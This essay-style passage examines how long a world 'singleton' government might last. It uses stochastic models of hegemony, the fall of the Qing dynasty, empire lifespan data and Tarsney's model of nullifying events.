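In one illustrative game, five players each choose between two conventions, G and B. Each pair of players gets 2 points each if both choose G, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Every period, one randomly chosen player can switch. That player usually picks the convention that earns more points against the other four, but with a small probability ε picks at random.

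A player does better with G only when at least two of the other four play it. If everyone plays B, two players must switch by mistake before a third has a reason to follow. Leaving G takes three mistakes, because after two, the remaining G players still do best by staying with G. The average wait is therefore of order 1/ε² to leave B and 1/ε³ to leave G, or about 10,000 and 1 million periods if ε is 0.01. The group plays G roughly 99% of the time, although it is certain to abandon G repeatedly.

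The same reasoning applies if a divided world can unify only when two rare events coincide and a singleton can fall only when three do. If each event has a probability of about 1% per period, a singleton exists roughly 99% of the time. If unification instead takes three events and collapse takes two, a singleton exists about 1% of the time. If collapse took five such events and each period were a year, a singleton would last for something like 10 billion years. That is longer than the Earth will be habitable, so its collapse would not matter in practice, even though it is inevitable in theory.

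Levine and Modica compare durable societies to airliners, which have spare engines, pilots and hydraulic systems. When a Crossair flight crashed near Zurich in 2001, investigators found seven separate things that had gone wrong, none of them very unlikely by itself. But extra safeguards greatly delay a society's collapse only if they do not share a flaw.

The economists then apply their mathematics to societies that compete for land, where a hegemony is a single society that controls all of it. At most one unit of land changes hands in each period. A society's ability to hold its land varies with disease, climate, recessions and changes in its institutions. Hegemonies usually fall to "zealots", groups so devoted to their cause that they can mobilise more power than any stable society. The zealots take land from a weakened hegemon piece by piece but cannot hold their own society together afterwards.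 Several societies then fight until one controls all the land again.

In this model, hegemonies always fall and always reappear, and the strongest kinds last longest. The world is under some hegemony most of the time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the weakest society holding land can lose it without any rare event. Whenever several powers share the land, the weakest can therefore be eliminated fairly easily, then the next weakest, until one is left. The model thus rules out a lasting balance of power by assumption. Anyone who thinks defence might become dominant would reject that assumption, and nothing in the model independently supports it.

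### The fall of the Qing dynasty

Levine and Modica test their account against the end of imperial China. They date its imperial institutions from about 605, when China introduced an examination system for officials. Those institutions disappeared in less than a year in 1911, when revolutionaries overthrew the Qing dynasty.

In the model, a hegemony defeats many rebellions before one succeeds, and the failed ones become larger and more frequent as the state weakens. The Qing defeated a series of revolts between 1839 and 1910, some of which lasted for years. The revolt that succeeded was much quicker. The model also implies this, because a rebellion that suffers serious reverses usually fails. Warlords, Nationalists and Communists then fought over China for about 35 years. By 1946 the Communists controlled about a quarter of it, and they took almost all the rest within about three years.

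The model also explains why the fighting between hegemonies should last longer than the fall of one or the rise of the next. If the land consists of many small units, a falling hegemon mostly loses them and a rising one mostly gains them, so each process takes time proportional to the number of units. In between, units change hands more or less at random, so this period lasts for a time proportional to the square of that number. Dividing the land into twice as many units therefore makes the fall and the rise take twice as long, and the fighting between them four times as long.

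If we take the dates at face value, China was under one order about 97% of the time, for about 1,300 years, and between orders for less than 40. This overstates China's unity. Dynasties rose and fell during those centuries, and China was sometimes divided, as in the twelfth century, when the Song dynasty ruled only the south. Levine and Modica count how long a set of institutions survived, not how long one government ruled without a break. They also present China as an illustration, and one well-chosen example is weak evidence for a general theory.

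The model's treatment of outsiders matters more for a world singleton. Outside powers, such as Britain, France and Japan when they put pressure on the Qing, do not compete for land in the model. They affect the hegemon only through shocks to its internal strength, as a plague or a recession would, and geography or better technology protects them from retaliation. A singleton would have no outsiders to weaken it, so on this account it should fall less often than the Qing and similar regimes did. But it could still fall, because recessions and disease would remain, and because the zealots in the model can come from a society that does not exist until it wins its first piece of the hegemon's land.

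### How long have empires lasted?

Historical data give a rough idea of how often large states have collapsed. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman analysed about forty empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years, the pattern produced by a constant risk of collapse of about 0.45% a year. An empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

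Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, which implies a hazard of about 0.34% a year. Their lifetimes did not depart significantly from the exponential pattern, although the test was lenient because the average came from the same data. The collapse hazard of 0.4% in the earlier example is close to what past empires faced.

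Ciliberti also measured an empire's size roughly by counting the modern countries within its borders. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically reached their maximum size and kept it until they fell. Longer-lived ones shrank noticeably in the last fifth of their existence. So an empire with stable territory could still collapse suddenly.

A larger study found a different effect of age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), this result held both for 324 states in a new dataset called MOROS and for 291 societies in an older one. Scheffer and colleagues suggest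 that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity and institutions that extract wealth from the population may make states more fragile. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, but the risk to a state eventually stops rising, so a few have lasted for millennia.

In one body of data, the risk of collapse stays the same as states age, and in the other it rises and then stays high. Permanence requires a risk that falls quickly, so neither pattern suggests that a government will become permanent simply by surviving.

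The size of the hazard is less certain, because it depends on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an end may be the collapse of a whole political and economic order, or only a change of dynasty or constitution, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. A singleton would survive most of these milder changes. Ciliberti's data are also inconsistent, counting each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but the Roman and Byzantine Empires as a single empire each, despite their own changes of dynasty. If many of the recorded ends were only changes of leadership, the data overstate how often supreme power broke up.

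Missing records distort the results in the opposite direction. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical datasets may over-represent long-lived states, perhaps because brief ones leave fewer traces. If so, the true average lifespan is shorter than the measured one, and the measured risk to young states is too low. This could account for some of the rise in risk with age that Scheffer and colleagues found.

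Larger polities do not seem to have lasted longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of historical borders, compares the size and duration of nearly 700 large polities between 3400 BC and AD 2024. Most, including the very largest, lasted only a few centuries, even though the comparison excludes any that lasted less than 50 years.

### How often have balances of power failed?

The two-way process also depends on how likely singletons are to form. According to an influential theory of international relations, states join forces against any power that threatens to dominate them, so no power ever succeeds. If this always worked, the formation hazard would be close to zero. Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but the theory was developed from modern European history, so European examples are a poor test of whether it holds elsewhere.

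*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) brings together eight case studies from outside modern Europe. They cover the ancient Middle East, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas and East Asia. The editors also compare their conclusions with a database that covers most of known international history. They find that this evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. For example, Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, Rome conquered the Mediterranean, and the Chinese state of Qin eliminated all its main rivals by 221 BC.

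These cases make it hard to argue that balancing will always prevent unification. But they can't be used to estimate how often unification happens, because the eight cases were chosen to test a theory and are not a random sample. Kaufman and colleagues also count forms of dominance that are too loose to qualify as a singleton. In East Asia between 1300 and 1900, for example, China was the leading power, but Korea and Japan kept their own governments.

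Overcoming a balance of power also did not make an empire last. Assyria had collapsed by 600 BC, a few decades after its greatest extent. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after unifying China, and the Han dynasty reunited most of the country within a few years. Regions have repeatedly moved from division to unity and back, as the two-way process assumes.

### Why a world government might last longer

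Every empire in these studies had neighbours, so these empires may be a poor guide to a world singleton. Ciliberti explains the constant hazard partly by the fact that an old empire, despite its experience, still has to compete with neighbours that keep adapting. This reason would not apply to a singleton, which might therefore become safer as it gained experience.

A computer simulation of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa gives a very rough idea of how much the absence of rivals could matter. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of the simulated states collapsed through internal crises, and growing rivals annexed the rest. If the same proportions applied to a collapse hazard of 0.4% a year, removing the rivals would leave a hazard of 0.12%. With a formation hazard of 0.1% a year, the share of time under a singleton would rise from 20% to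 about 45%.

The simulation also suggests that a lack of strong rivals does not guarantee that a state will last. As states grew larger, fewer rivals could invade them, but all of the largest empires eventually collapsed from within because their populations grew until there were too few elite positions for those who wanted them. The simulation assumes that this mechanism applies to every state, so the result partly follows from that assumption. An industrial world government, or one run by AI systems, might have quite different weaknesses.

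Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent every threat to its own supremacy, and no past empire could do that. Historical collapse rates therefore come entirely from states that were not singletons, most of which relied on messengers who travelled by horse or ship. Both facts suggest that a true singleton would collapse less often than past empires did. However, this advantage depends on preventing any province from breaking away, because a province that did so would immediately become an outside rival that other provinces could turn to for help.

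### A million years of world government

Even a very durable singleton could occupy only a small part of the future. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, dissolve into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth will support life. If life here has another 500 million years, the fraction is 0.2%, even though that government would have lasted several hundred times longer than any empire in history.

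The fraction is small only if no other singleton follows. If each collapse leaves the formation hazard at 0.1% a year, million-year singletons will alternate with gaps of about 1,000 years, and the world will be unified 99.9% of the time.

But even short gaps could matter a lot. Assadi's main concern is that competition might take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Early farmers were less well fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Competition can also change what people value, and so what future they choose when they next have the chance. Even if each gap lasted only a thousand years after a million years of unity, it might undo the previous singleton's policies, because the founders of the next one would have grown up in a world shaped by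 rivalry.

### How long would unification make a difference?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether people today can predictably improve the distant future, given that later events may cancel what they achieve. The paper offers a way to calculate how long the effects of a change might last. Tarsney supposes that someone puts the world into a better state, such as having a surviving civilisation instead of none. A negative nullifying event destroys that state, while a positive one would bring it about even if nobody had acted. After either kind of event, the original action no longer makes a difference. If these events occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*).

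Tarsney's main example is human survival, but the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, notes that the model could also apply to lasting improvements in political institutions. Suppose the world could either unify this year or stay divided. The difference between these outcomes would disappear if the unified world later collapsed or the divided world later unified, so the rate *r* is *p* + *q*, or 0.5% a year in the original example. At that rate, the difference falls by half in about 139 years and to less than 1% of its initial size in a thousand. By then, the world has about a 20% chance of being unified, whatever happened this year.

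The difference fades even if singletons are permanent. With *q* at zero and *p* at 0.1%, the gap between a world that unifies today and one that stays divided still shrinks by 0.1% a year. So if a singleton is inevitable and permanent, unifying today would have almost no effect on whether the world is unified in 10,000 years, but it could greatly affect which singleton rules. Unifying later under somebody else would not establish the laws and values of the singleton that could have formed today.

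Such a difference would have to be very durable to justify a large sacrifice now. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes as public health programmes in poorer countries and research to prevent pandemics. In the version of the model where humanity settles space, the research has the higher expected value only if *r*, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.0135% a year, or one every 7,400 years. This threshold depends on Tarsney's assumptions about the size of the benefits, so it does not carry over directly to world government, but the 0.5% rate in the singleton example is 37 times higher.

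Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring the view that the far future should guide our choices. Another, more substantive reason is that our inability to imagine what could destroy a future civilisation is only weak evidence that it would be safe. Nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the threats that most worry people today, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and superintelligent AI. Similarly, if a singleton's designers cannot think of anything that might bring it down, that is only weak evidence that it would be safe.

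Tarsney also considers people who are unsure of the collapse rate. Suppose someone is 90% confident that singletons have a collapse hazard of 0.4% a year and thinks there is a 10% chance that they never end. With a formation hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance that a singleton exists in the very distant future is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second, so the overall chance is 28% (90% of 20%, plus 10%). More than a third of that 28% comes from the possibility that singletons never end, which this person thinks unlikely.

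How long a singleton had already lasted would change these odds. A singleton with a 0.4% yearly chance of collapse would have only about one chance in 3,000 of lasting 2,000 years, so one that reached that age would almost certainly be less prone to collapse than past empires. But its age would be very little evidence that it was permanent. A singleton with a 0.001% yearly chance of collapse would have a 98% chance of lasting 2,000 years, but would still collapse after 100,000 years on average.
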